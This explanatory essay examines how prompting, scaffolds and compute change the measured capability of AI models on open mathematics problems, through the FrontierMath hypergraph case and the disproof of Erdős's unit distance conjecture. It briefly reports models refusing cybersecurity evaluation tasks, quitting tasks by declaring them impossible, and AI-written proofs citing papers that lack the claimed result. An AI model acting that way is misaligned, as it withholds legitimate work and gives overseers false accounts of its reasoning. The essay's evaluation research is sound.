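# Open Mathematics Problems and the Elicitation Gap: How Prompting and Effort Change What AI Models Appear Able to Do

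## What elicitation is, and how a solution to an open problem is checked

Elicitation is everything people do to get a trained AI model to show what it can do. It includes the prompts they write, the software and tools they put around the model, the time and money they let it spend, and sometimes a little further training. Test results depend on it, sometimes heavily. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, a report by the AI-testing research organisation Epoch AI, describes a run in the first half of 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro tried a set of open mathematics problems and solved none of them. Within weeks, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got the same model to solve one, a question about hypergraphs. The first test may have understated the model's ability, or the second result may have owed something to luck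 or to what Barreto and Price contributed.

Here, a model is the trained network, which stays fixed while people test it. Test-time compute is the computation a model does while working on a task, as opposed to during training. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts both use more of it. The default prompt is the plain statement of the task in the setting a tester or user would try first. For the pilot version of the open-problem set introduced by Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, that meant giving the problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think in their ordinary web apps.

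A scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, helper agents and repeated turns. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists scaffolding as one of several standard techniques. The others are prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and picking the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another.

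### The gap as a formula

Write S(M, e) for the score of model M under elicitation method e, and e₀ for the default. The elicitation gap within a budget B is then

G = max S(M, e) − S(M, e₀),

where the maximum runs over all methods e that cost no more than B. If the default itself fits inside the budget, G cannot be negative. Nobody can try every method, so in practice the first term is the score under the best method anyone has found so far, and G can grow from one month to the next while the model stays exactly as it was.

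There has to be a limit on what e may contain, because almost any model would get full marks if the prompt included the finished proof. A mathematical hint, meaning information in the prompt that supplies part of the mathematics (such as the method, or whether the conjecture is true), therefore has to count separately from a prompt that only asks for more effort. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, raises the same problem if the examples include solutions.

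A measured score S(M, e) is a lower bound on M's ability, because someone else may find a better prompt. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies this to model developers, noting that a third party with a better harness or more compute can exceed the developer's own test results. An upper bound requires further assumptions, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes some mundane ways they can fail. For example, a model might do a task best by using strategies quite unlike the human demonstrations that testers fine-tuned it on.

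The lower bound holds only if the score counts genuine successes, so a faulty checker or a memorised answer invalidates it. Selection can also inflate the score. If a tester tries thirty prompts once each and reports the best score, that score partly reflects the prompt and partly chance. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends that evaluators improve their methods on one set of tasks and then take the score from another.

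G also depends on the choice of B and e₀. Raising B from ten dollars a problem to ten thousand lets more methods qualify, so G can only stay the same or rise. The choice of e₀ is easier to overlook. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a set of small puzzle games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. The same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older moves instead of dropping them.

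G is at least 25 points if the official harness is the default, but this improvement adds nothing to G if the default is the settings OpenAI uses in its own products, because those settings already include it. Both choices are defensible. The benchmark's designers deliberately chose a generic harness to compare models on equal terms, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number.

Wording alone can change whether a model answers a question correctly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on the original wording of test questions with the share it answers correctly under at least one paraphrase, and finds the second figure substantially higher. This shows that a result from a single phrasing is weak evidence of what a model can do, though the difference between the two figures is not quite G, because it allows a different wording for every question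 and counts lucky answers.

### Gains without retraining

The idea predates the recent mathematics. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts techniques for improving a model after its initial training into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning.

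Benchmarks use incompatible scales, so they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C scores p, and adding the technique raises its score to p*. If a model without the technique would need an estimated C′ of training computation to reach p*, the gain is C′/C. Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's gain on those benchmarks is above 20.

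Most of the techniques scored above 5 and many above 20, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Running costs varied far more, from no increase to a hundredfold increase. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and put little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark also may not carry over to another, whereas extra training compute tends to improve performance broadly. Their list includes asking a model to think step by step, which 2026 models do without being asked, so the same gains shouldn't be expected today.

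Safety evaluators took up the problem soon afterwards. *Frontier Lag* (2026) traces it through the work of Apollo Research, METR and the UK institute. Apollo said in 2024 that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed when testers use better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about a test configuration.

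### Why a model fails

A model may score zero on a test because it cannot do the task, does not try, stops too early, or is hampered by its scaffold. Only the first of these reflects a limit on the model's ability.

The most obvious way a model can fail to try is by refusing. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records of nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten times each. In at least 30% of its attempts, one model did not engage with the task. It repeatedly sent variants of an apology, mostly through the tool for submitting answers. The institute concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had never attempted.

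The obstacle looks different in mathematics, where Epoch AI's early tests found that models sometimes "recognize the problem as open and simply give up". Feasibility belief here means whether a model acts as if a task can be done, which affects whether it tries. The term describes only a pattern of behaviour, not what goes on inside the network.

Stopping early was also common in the cybersecurity records. Three models quit some tasks partway through, either declaring the task impossible, asking the user for help, or summarizing their progress and no longer using the tools. The newest model from each of the two developers almost never did this, so it is not a fixed trait of such systems. METR's guidelines list similar behaviors, such as an agent with plenty of budget left submitting an unchecked answer or settling for an easier version of the task.

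In the puzzle games above, the scaffold hurt the model's performance. METR gives a simpler example, in which a bug cuts off the task instructions and the model never receives the whole question.

METR sorts failures by how easily a tester could fix them. "Spurious" failures, such as refusals and bugs, have an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks, and evaluators should fix them before counting any results. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, though METR says a scaffold that nobody has built yet might fix even these. Other failures fall in between because fixing them involves a tradeoff. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to hurry would hurt its performance on other tasks. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories are valid.

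So we can conclude that a model cannot solve a problem only after ruling out other explanations for its failure, and on a hard problem there are many. A model may engage fully, use its whole budget in a good scaffold, and still fail because it finds a working approach only once in twenty tries.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

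pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05, a single attempt fails 95% of the time, but twenty attempts produce at least one success about 64% of the time. Epoch AI's standard procedure, described in its *About FrontierMath*, is to run each model four times on each problem. A model with p = 0.05 would fail all four runs about 81% of the time.

The formula applies to a single problem. Across a set of problems p varies, and putting its average into the formula gives the wrong result. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, its average p is 0.5 and its pass@k is 0.5 for every k, but the formula would give 94% at k = 4. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) therefore defines pass@k for a set as the average of the single-problem values. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of failing every attempt at a given problem falls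 exponentially with the number of attempts, but a long tail of problems with tiny p makes the average improve far more slowly, as a power law.

Small samples cause a separate error. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that putting a measured success rate into the formula gives results that are consistently too low. If c of n attempts succeeded, a better estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With one success in four attempts, this estimate of pass@2 is 0.50, while the earlier formula gives 0.44.

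All of this supposes that somebody can recognise the success when it comes. For an exam question there is an answer key.

### How open problems differ

An open problem is a question with no known published solution when the model attempts it. Open problems vary widely in difficulty and in how much attention they have received. The mathematicians who contributed to the pilot of Epoch AI's problem set estimated how many colleagues had seriously attempted each problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician, working full time, would need for an even chance of solving it. Those guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, although the contributors stressed that such guesses might be no better than noise. Epoch AI now sorts the problems into four tiers of significance. A problem in the lowest tier is at least ten years old and has been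 worked on by at least two independent teams. A problem in the highest tier would interest the median mathematician in any field.

The questions that Paul Erdős posed or popularised vary at least as much. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues them on a website. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the ones AI solved were obscure, had been forgotten until the website listed them, and were solved by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Others, such as the unit distance conjecture, were famous, and many papers had been written about them. A report that AI solved an open problem therefore needs to include who had tried to solve it before.

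Sometimes a problem thought to be open has already been solved. Contamination is the presence of a solution, or most of one, in a model's training data or search results. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. As SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts, the model had found existing papers that Bloom did not know about, and Weil deleted the post. Milder cases are harder to judge. On one very hard benchmark question with a known answer, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro had apparently skipped much of the intended work by using a 2011 preprint unknown to the question's author. Adamczewski and Bloom treat contamination as a spectrum that runs from copying a proof to recombining known techniques, as much human research does.

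### Three ways to check a solution

The easiest way to check a solution is with a program, which is possible when a problem requires an object that is very hard to find but easy to test once found. One problem in Epoch AI's set required a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular group of symmetries, the Mathieu group M₂₃. A computer can quickly confirm that a polynomial has this property, but no known search method could find one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* change log records a solution by Huang and colleagues in August 2026. When a problem requires a construction that works for every whole number, the model submits an algorithm and the program tests it on selected cases, which can give strong evidence that the algorithm always works but not a proof.

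Most of mathematics does not come in this form. A program can also accept a correct object but cannot prove that none exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution the program could accept, so a model's failure on one of them may not reflect its ability. The programs can also be wrong. In July 2026, Epoch AI withdrew two problems because it no longer trusted their verifiers to recognise correct solutions.

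Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, can be used to check solutions to many more problems. Adamczewski and Bloom have models prove either a conjecture or its negation, so a model can still succeed if the conjecture is false. A tool called Comparator then ensures that any proof it accepts is valid by comparing the submission with a trusted copy of the statement, rejecting any extra assumptions, and replaying the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the small core program that does the checking.

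A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as Bloom did for the statements that his and Adamczewski's software had translated into Lean. The larger drawback for measuring ability is that the score mixes two skills, finding an argument and writing it in Lean. A model scores zero if it finds a correct argument but fails to write it in Lean, perhaps because the argument relies on textbook results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library.

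Expert referees can check any written solution, but it takes a lot of specialist work. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had 30 specialists grade 39 AI-written solutions to ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it, and the grades ranged from essentially flawless through minor and major revisions to rejection. The referees repeatedly found a fault that a non-specialist would probably miss. Solutions gave the routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest one, calling it standard or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result.

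Grades of this kind involve judgment, and what counts as correct depends on the rubric. For its third batch, in October 2026, First Proof scored submissions from −1 to 1 and counted 0.5 or higher as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten correct by that standard. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the threshold allows proofs with small, easily corrected errors, and advises against combining the two batches into a single success rate.

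Some researchers now use AI models as referees. In *OpenProblemBench* (2026), four models review each submission separately and are told not to fill in missing steps themselves. This scales far better than assembling 30 specialists, but a reviewing model may miss a plausible-looking gap in a proof for the same reason that a model wrote it.

Solutions to the hypergraph problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved have been checked in all three ways, if one expert counts as a panel. Epoch AI had a verifier program for the problem. Its *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed the first solution. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* later formalized an explicit construction for the full problem in Lean.

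## One problem, several models: the hypergraph case

The hypergraph problem comes from the study of infinite series. Some series converge only because their positive and negative terms cancel, and from any such series you can select terms whose sum goes to infinity. The mathematician Will Brian had shown that for any three of these series, you can select terms at the same positions in each so that all three sums go to infinity, but that this can fail for four. In *Choosing between incompatible ideals*, Brian and Larson (2019) asked how many series are needed to guarantee that one choice of positions works for at least n of them. They got an upper bound from a finite puzzle about hypergraphs.

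### The problem

A hypergraph is a set of points, called vertices, together with a collection of subsets of them, called edges. H(n) is the largest number of vertices a hypergraph can have if every vertex lies in some edge and, for any choice of edges, at most n vertices lie in exactly one of the chosen edges. For example, take n = 2 and the edges {a, c} and {b, c}. Either edge alone contains two vertices. If both are chosen, only a and b lie in exactly one edge, because c lies in both. This hypergraph has three vertices, so H(2) is at least 3, and in fact H(2) = 3.

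Brian and Larson built large examples by joining smaller ones. Suppose n is even, and take two hypergraphs that each keep the count to n/2. Add n/2 new vertices and put every one of them in every edge of both. If you pick a single edge, it contributes at most n/2 old vertices plus the n/2 new ones, so the count is at most n. If you pick two or more edges, each new vertex lies in several of them and stops counting, which leaves at most n/2 from each half. Odd n works in almost the same way. Starting from a single vertex, the construction reaches k(n) vertices, where

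k(1) = 1, k(2m) = 2k(m) + m and k(2m + 1) = k(m) + k(m + 1) + m

for every whole number m from 1 on. This gives k(2) = 2 + 1 = 3, k(3) = 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 and, further along, k(20) = 2 × 25 + 10 = 60.

So H(n) is at least k(n), which grows like ½ n log₂ n. Brian and Larson also proved that H(n) is at most n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which grows like n ln n. For large n, the upper bound is about 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 times the lower bound. The open problem was to show that H(n) ≥ c·k(n) for some constant c > 1 and every n ≥ 15.

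Smaller improvements already existed. In the problem statement he wrote for Epoch AI, Brian describes a 2021 master's thesis by Jacob Page that raised the lower bound for most values of n, for example from 60 to 64 at n = 20. Page's gain becomes negligible compared with k(n) as n grows, whereas an improvement by a constant factor, even 1.01, would not. Brian also estimated that a brute-force search for a 45-vertex example at n = 15 would take about 10^138 years on the fastest computers, even under generous assumptions. Most people who had worked on H(n) thought progress would need a conceptual breakthrough.

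Brian told Epoch AI that about ten mathematicians knew the problem well and that five to ten had made a serious attempt. He guessed that an expert would need roughly one to three months to solve it.

### What the first test covered

The pilot version of Epoch AI's benchmark included the problem in three forms. The warm-up required 64 vertices at n = 20, which Page had already achieved. The "single challenge" required 66, and the full problem required the constant-factor improvement. An earlier version of Epoch AI's problem page lists GPT-5.2 Pro as failing all three and Gemini 3 Deep Think as failing the full problem.

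GPT-5.4 Pro's score of zero followed in early March 2026, but it's hard to establish whether that score covers this problem. The problem was certainly in the benchmark at the time, since Epoch AI's change log records its removal only on 31 July. But Epoch AI's report on the test gives only one result for the whole set, and it doesn't include the prompt or the number of attempts. The earlier problem page lists other models' failures, but its only entry for GPT-5.4 Pro is the later success, which may have replaced a failure. Presumably GPT-5.4 Pro tried this problem and failed, but neither page documents that attempt.

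### The conversation with GPT-5.4 Pro

Price had a candidate solution soon after OpenAI released the model. In a post quoted in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, he wrote that he had sent it to Barreto two days earlier and that it was the first solution sent to Greg Burnham at Epoch AI for checking.

Epoch AI published the transcript. The first message told the model not to search the internet and called the task a test of how well it could craft "non-trivial, novel and creative solutions". It then restated the problem and ended by reminding the model that the argument might need creative and novel elements. It suggested no method and did not mention Brian and Larson's paper.

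The prompt on Epoch AI's page has the same definition, recursion and threshold of n = 15 as Barreto and Price's, and the same demand for a Python function that outputs the hypergraphs. Both include an instruction to show that an improvement exists, which is a small mathematical hint because nobody had yet proved that one did. They differ mostly in tone. Epoch AI asks for an improvement on a known bound, which sounds like research, while Barreto and Price's prompt is closer to an exam question that needs imagination.

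GPT-5.4 Pro's first reply already had the key idea of joining four hypergraphs at once instead of two. Suppose the count is at most 3 in each of the four, and the combined hypergraph is allowed up to 12. Brian and Larson's method would join the four in pairs and then join the pairs. This adds 12 new vertices, with 3 shared by the first pair, 3 by the second pair and 6 by all four. The model's arrangement adds 13, with one for each of the six pairs of hypergraphs, one for each of the four triples and three shared by all four. As before, a new vertex belongs to every edge of the hypergraphs that share it.

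To see why the thirteenth vertex fits, pick one edge from each of several blocks:

- One block gives at most 3 old vertices and 9 new ones.
- Two blocks give at most 6 old and 6 new.
- Three blocks give at most 9 old and 3 new.
- Four blocks give at most 12 old and no new ones.

The maximum is 12 every time. In the old arrangement, one edge from each block of the first pair gives at most 6 in total, because all the new vertices in those edges now lie in two picked edges. Half the allowance goes unused there. (Picking several edges from the same block doesn't break the new arrangement either. Any new vertex shared by that block stops counting, and the block itself still contributes at most 3.)

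Because the construction is recursive, the small gain of an extra vertex in twelve recurs at every scale and becomes a constant factor. The first reply claimed a factor of 57/56 for every n from 15 on, starting with 44 vertices at n = 15, where k(15) is 43. It included the Python function but left several finite checks to the reader. At n = 20 its recurrence gives 62 vertices, more than Brian and Larson's 60 but fewer than Page's 64. This was enough because the full problem asked only for an improvement over k(n).

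Barreto and Price then asked the model how the new bound behaves for large n. According to its response, the ratio of the bound to k(n) approaches 13/12, an improvement of about 8%.

Their next message did contain real mathematical help. It linked to Brian and Larson's paper, pointed out the conjecture that the constant could go higher still, and asked how far the model could push it. GPT-5.4 Pro generalised its construction from four blocks to any number t. The leading term of the resulting bound is n ln n multiplied by

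(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t) / ln t.

This coefficient is 0.72 for t = 2 (the original construction), 0.78 for t = 4 and 0.91 for t = 100, and it approaches 1 as t grows. Brian and Larson's upper bound also has coefficient 1, so H(n) grows like n ln n. This is a much stronger result than Epoch AI had asked for. Brian said he had wondered whether this approach might be possible, but that "it seemed hard to work out".

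Later in the conversation, the model searched for good constructions at particular values of n between 15 and 25, and Barreto and Price asked for a self-contained write-up that could pass journal review. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* confirms the main result in about 6,300 lines, proving that H(n) ≥ (26/25)·k(n) for every n from 15 on. It also proves the stronger lower bound for large n, although the matching upper bound still relies on Brian and Larson's published proof. The conversation led to a solution of the general problem, but at n = 20 the formalized construction gives 65 vertices, one more than Page's and one short of the 66 required in the one specific case Epoch AI had posed.

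How much we can learn about AI from this result depends partly on the quality of the problem, which Brian and Epoch AI judge somewhat differently. Brian called the solution exciting and planned to write it up for publication, with Barreto and Price as optional coauthors. Epoch AI dropped the problem in July because it decided in hindsight that the problem fell below the benchmark's minimum bar for notability, regardless of what the AI's solution contained. Both can be right, since the problem mattered to a few specialists who couldn't solve it.

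### Did the prompters do the work?

One reader of Epoch AI's announcement compared the episode to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. On this view, two mathematically capable people and the problem's author deserve most of the credit, because they found a sequence of prompts that drew out the answer.

The transcript is evidence against this for the problem as Epoch AI posed it. The model gave the four-block construction in its reply to the first message, so feedback from Barreto and Price could not have steered it there. Brian did not take part in the conversation. He contributed the problem statement, which every model tested on the problem received in some form.

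The objection is stronger for the n ln n result. Barreto and Price knew that the paper conjectured a better constant, gave the model the paper and asked for a better result. The model might have stopped at 8% without them. But they gave it a target without suggesting how to reach it, and the model came up with the weights that make the t-block construction work.

Barreto and Price also chose the problem and recognised that the reply was worth sending to an expert. The transcript of a successful conversation doesn't show how many unsuccessful ones came before it, and we would need that number to estimate how often the prompt works. Barreto may also have had a stake in the outcome. By the time of a later Erdős result, he was saying he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. None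 of this affects whether the proof is correct.

Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It counted the hypergraph problem as solved by AI, but in August it declined to count the M₂₃ polynomial after one author said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human reasoning and the AI's.

The best answer to the Clever Hans objection, however, comes from runs in which nobody was there to give cues.

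### Six models, four runs each

After Barreto and Price's success, Epoch AI finished a general scaffold for its open problems and ran other models on this one, four times each. GPT-5.4 here is the ordinary version at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, not GPT-5.4 Pro. The last column of the table gives the exact 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts, roughly the range of true success rates that are plausible after four runs.

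| Model | Runs solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 2 of 4 | 7–93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 4 | 7–93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 1 of 4 | 0.6–81% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (max) | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |

Models from three companies solved the problem without Barreto, Price or their prompt. These models were available before or at the same time as GPT-5.4 Pro, so GPT-5.4 Pro's solution can't have been in their training data. Epoch AI also credits Geby Jaff with eliciting a solution shortly after the first. The successes in the scaffold amount to less than what Barreto and Price got from GPT-5.4 Pro, because they are only constructions that satisfied the verifier program. Epoch AI did not check whether the models in the scaffold could go on to write a self-contained proof of the general result.

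Epoch AI ran the last three models in the table to find out which model was the first that could solve the problem, but four runs are too few to tell. A model with a 60% success rate would fail all four about 2.6% of the time, which is why the interval for zero successes is so wide. A model with a 42% success rate, the combined rate of the three successful models, would fail all four about 12% of the time.

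When the runs are pooled, the three successful models solved the problem in 5 of 12 runs, and the others in 0 of 12. If the five successes had fallen at random among the 24 runs, all five would have landed in the first group with probability C(12,5)/C(24,5) = 792/42,504, or about 1.9%. Fisher's exact test, which also counts the equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.04.

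That figure is probably too optimistic. It treats the 12 runs in each group as interchangeable, although they come from three models that may have quite different success rates. If we count models instead of runs, three out of three solved the problem at least once in one group and none out of three in the other. The two-sided p-value is then 0.10, the lowest possible with six models split evenly. Epoch AI also chose the second group after seeing the first group succeed, so nobody had fixed the comparison in advance.

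Still, this is useful evidence, and reports of AI solutions often lack it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* argues, about a different AI result, that a solution doesn't show models are getting smarter unless someone also shows that earlier models couldn't produce it. Otherwise the solution might reflect a wider search, an unusually easy problem or slightly better elicitation. Epoch AI's runs provide a small control of this sort because they used the same scaffold and prompt for every model. The earlier web-app tests also suggest that older models couldn't solve the problem, since GPT-5.2 Pro couldn't match Page's 64 vertices even in the warm-up.

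Together, the results make it likely that the newer models were better at this problem, but they don't show that the older ones were incapable of solving it. The comparisons within a single company are weaker evidence. GPT-5.4 solved the problem in 2 of 4 attempts and GPT-5.2 in 0 of 4, with a two-sided p-value of 0.43. Opus 4.6 solved it in 1 of 4 and Opus 4.5 in 0 of 4, which is no evidence of a difference. Epoch AI could not make the same comparison for Gemini because Google had already retired Gemini 3 Pro.

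### Ranking the models and measuring the prompt

The table is weak evidence for ranking GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro above Opus 4.6, because one more successful run would have put Opus level with them. Even two models with the same 3-in-8 chance of solving the problem on each run would get different scores in about 72% of four-run comparisons.

The effect of Barreto and Price's prompt is even harder to estimate. The wording changed between GPT-5.4 Pro's zero and its success, and the setting and number of attempts may have changed too. The model itself may also have changed slightly, because Epoch AI tested it before its public release. Any of these changes, or chance, could explain the different outcomes.

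Chance is a plausible explanation here. The ordinary GPT-5.4 solved the problem in two of four runs with Epoch AI's plain prompt. If GPT-5.4 Pro had a similar success rate with that prompt, a single attempt would fail half the time and two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. The encouragement to be creative might have contributed nothing. But the ordinary GPT-5.4 had a scaffold around it, which may have helped, so we can't infer from its runs how well the plain prompt works in a chat window.

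The case therefore can't be used to measure the elicitation gap as the previous section defined it, but it does show that GPT-5.4 Pro could solve a problem from a benchmark on which its reported score was zero. Anyone who took that zero as the limit of the model's ability would have been proved wrong within weeks. Finding out how much of the difference came from the prompt would require running GPT-5.4 Pro repeatedly with each wording in the same setting. Telling a 25% success rate from a 50% one with reasonable reliability takes about 58 runs per wording. Because the solution is now public, the test would only work on models trained before March 2026.

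## Two laboratories, one conjecture: the unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is one of the best known in its field, unlike the hypergraph problem, which about ten mathematicians knew well. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly distance 1 apart among n points in the plane. Paul Erdős posed it in 1946, and it is number 90 in Thomas Bloom's online catalogue. In May 2026 an OpenAI model showed that the answer Erdős expected was wrong. Soon afterwards, Anthropic employees reported that their company's model, Claude Mythos, could solve the problem too.

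Whether we can conclude that the best models in general had reached the required level by then depends on what each model proved, how each company ran it, and what Anthropic's staff already knew when they tried.

### Two versions of the conjecture

Let u(n) denote the largest possible number of pairs at distance 1 among n points in the plane. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking a square grid until a carefully chosen distance within it became 1, which gives n^(1+c/log log n) pairs for some constant c > 0. The exponent tends to 1 because log log n tends to infinity, though extremely slowly.

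Erdős thought this was essentially the best possible. His 1946 conjecture was that there is a constant C with u(n) ≤ n^(1+C/log log n) for all large n. A weaker version is that u(n) ≤ n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to 0 as n grows. Alon, Bloom and colleagues recount in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that Erdős offered $300 in 1982, and later $500, for proving or disproving this weaker version, called the prize version here. A construction whose exponent exceeds 1 + C/log log n for every C but still tends to 1 would disprove the 1946 version but not the prize version.

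Mathematicians had reasons to believe both. Nobody had improved much on Erdős's grid in 80 years, although the best upper bound from 1984, about n^(4/3), was still far above it. Morrison adds in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* that a 2025 theorem supported the conjecture. For most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, the theorem limits the number of unit distances to about n log₂ n, fewer than Erdős's grid achieves with ordinary distance.

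On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a proof that for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, n points can be arranged with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance. This disproves both versions. The model's proof gave no value for δ. A simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and one of them, Will Sawin, then found an argument for δ = 0.014. By July the record was 0.0358, according to *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new.

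### How the counterexample works

Erdős's grid relies on numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in many ways. Two grid points that differ by a steps across and b steps up are √(a² + b²) apart. The number 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 equals 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24². Each sum gives eight directions, counting signs and order, so a point well inside a large grid has 32 others at distance √1105.

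Each additional prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles this number. But the distance must fit inside the grid, which limits the product of the primes to roughly n and the number of primes to roughly log n / log log n. A typical point therefore has about 2^(log n/log log n) neighbours, or n^(log 2/log log n).

OpenAI's model kept the list of primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. The grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, the complex numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Number theorists study many larger systems of this kind. A system's degree is the number of whole numbers needed to specify one element. The Gaussian integers have degree 2, and in them the prime 5 splits into two factors, 2 + i and 2 − i. In a system of high degree, the same prime can split into many more.

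Suppose the degree is 2f and each of t chosen primes splits as far as it can. The factors form tf pairs, and there are 2^(tf) ways to choose one from each pair. Dividing numbers built from these choices by their complex conjugates gives steps of length 1. Some choices are lost because factorisation in these systems may not be unique, but this reduces the count by at most a factor of H^f for a constant H, leaving at least (2^t/H)^f different steps.

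The proof then takes a bounded region of the system containing n points, where n is at most e^(Bf) for another constant B. In a suitable region, points have at least e^(γf/2) neighbours on average, where γ = t log 2 − log H. Because of the bound on n, this average is at least n^(γ/(2B)), a fixed power of n. The fixed exponent is the whole improvement over Erdős's construction, in which the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows.

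These points sit in a space of 2f dimensions, but the problem is about the plane, so the construction keeps only one complex coordinate of each point. The points remain distinct, and every step still has length 1 because it has absolute value 1 in every coordinate. Bloom's post *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* describes the general idea as finding a construction that gains only a constant factor, then taking versions of it in more and more dimensions.

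The hard part is finding systems of ever higher degree in which H stays fixed and the same primes keep splitting, with enough of them to make γ positive. Number theorists have had a method for this since Golod and Shafarevich's work in the 1960s. They had used it in coding theory and sphere packing, but nobody had applied it to points in the plane.

### How OpenAI ran its model

OpenAI calls the model a new general-purpose reasoning model. The company says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, scaffolded it to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at the unit distance problem. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one.

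The proof paper, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, reproduces the prompt, which was written by AI. The prompt defines the problem, requests a complete resolution of the 1946 version, specifies what a proof and a disproof would each have to establish, and states that partial progress does not count. It contains no mathematical hints and does not favour a disproof. People at OpenAI examined the answer closely only after an automated grader had reported high confidence in it. Outside number theorists later confirmed the proof.

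This is fairly clean evidence about ability, since nobody was steering the model. The prompt was also much closer to a default one than those used on some other problems. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI, in the prompt it published for a later graph theory proof, told the model to spend at least eight hours before giving up.

It is unclear how reliable that ability was, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of problems in the collection or the number of attempts at each. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 300 problems, for example, would solve at least one about 95% of the time. Any problem it solved would look like one it can do, although a new attempt would fail 99 times out of 100. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the mathematicians who wrote with Alon, makes the related complaint that the result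 doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

The remedy is to run the problem again, which OpenAI did after verifying the proof. It measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. It published the results as a chart, without stating success rates in the text of the announcement. The text refers only to "our models", so it does not establish whether any model then available to the public could solve the problem. Such a chart can show how much of the elicitation gap extra compute alone closes, but not how the same models would do with a different prompt or scaffold.

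OpenAI also released an edited account of the model's reasoning, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. The model considers both proving and disproving the conjecture. It tries sums of generic unit vectors, which form a hypercube and give only about ½ n log₂ n unit-distance pairs, then roots of unity, then arrangements borrowed from finite fields. None gives more pairs than the grid. It later observes that the coordinates in an extreme example might have enormous algebraic degree, and concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Arul Shankar, who also contributed to the companion paper, noted that a significant majority of the model's thoughts were attempts to build a counterexample. According to Bloom, people had probably spent most of their effort trying to prove the conjecture.

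### What Claude Mythos proved

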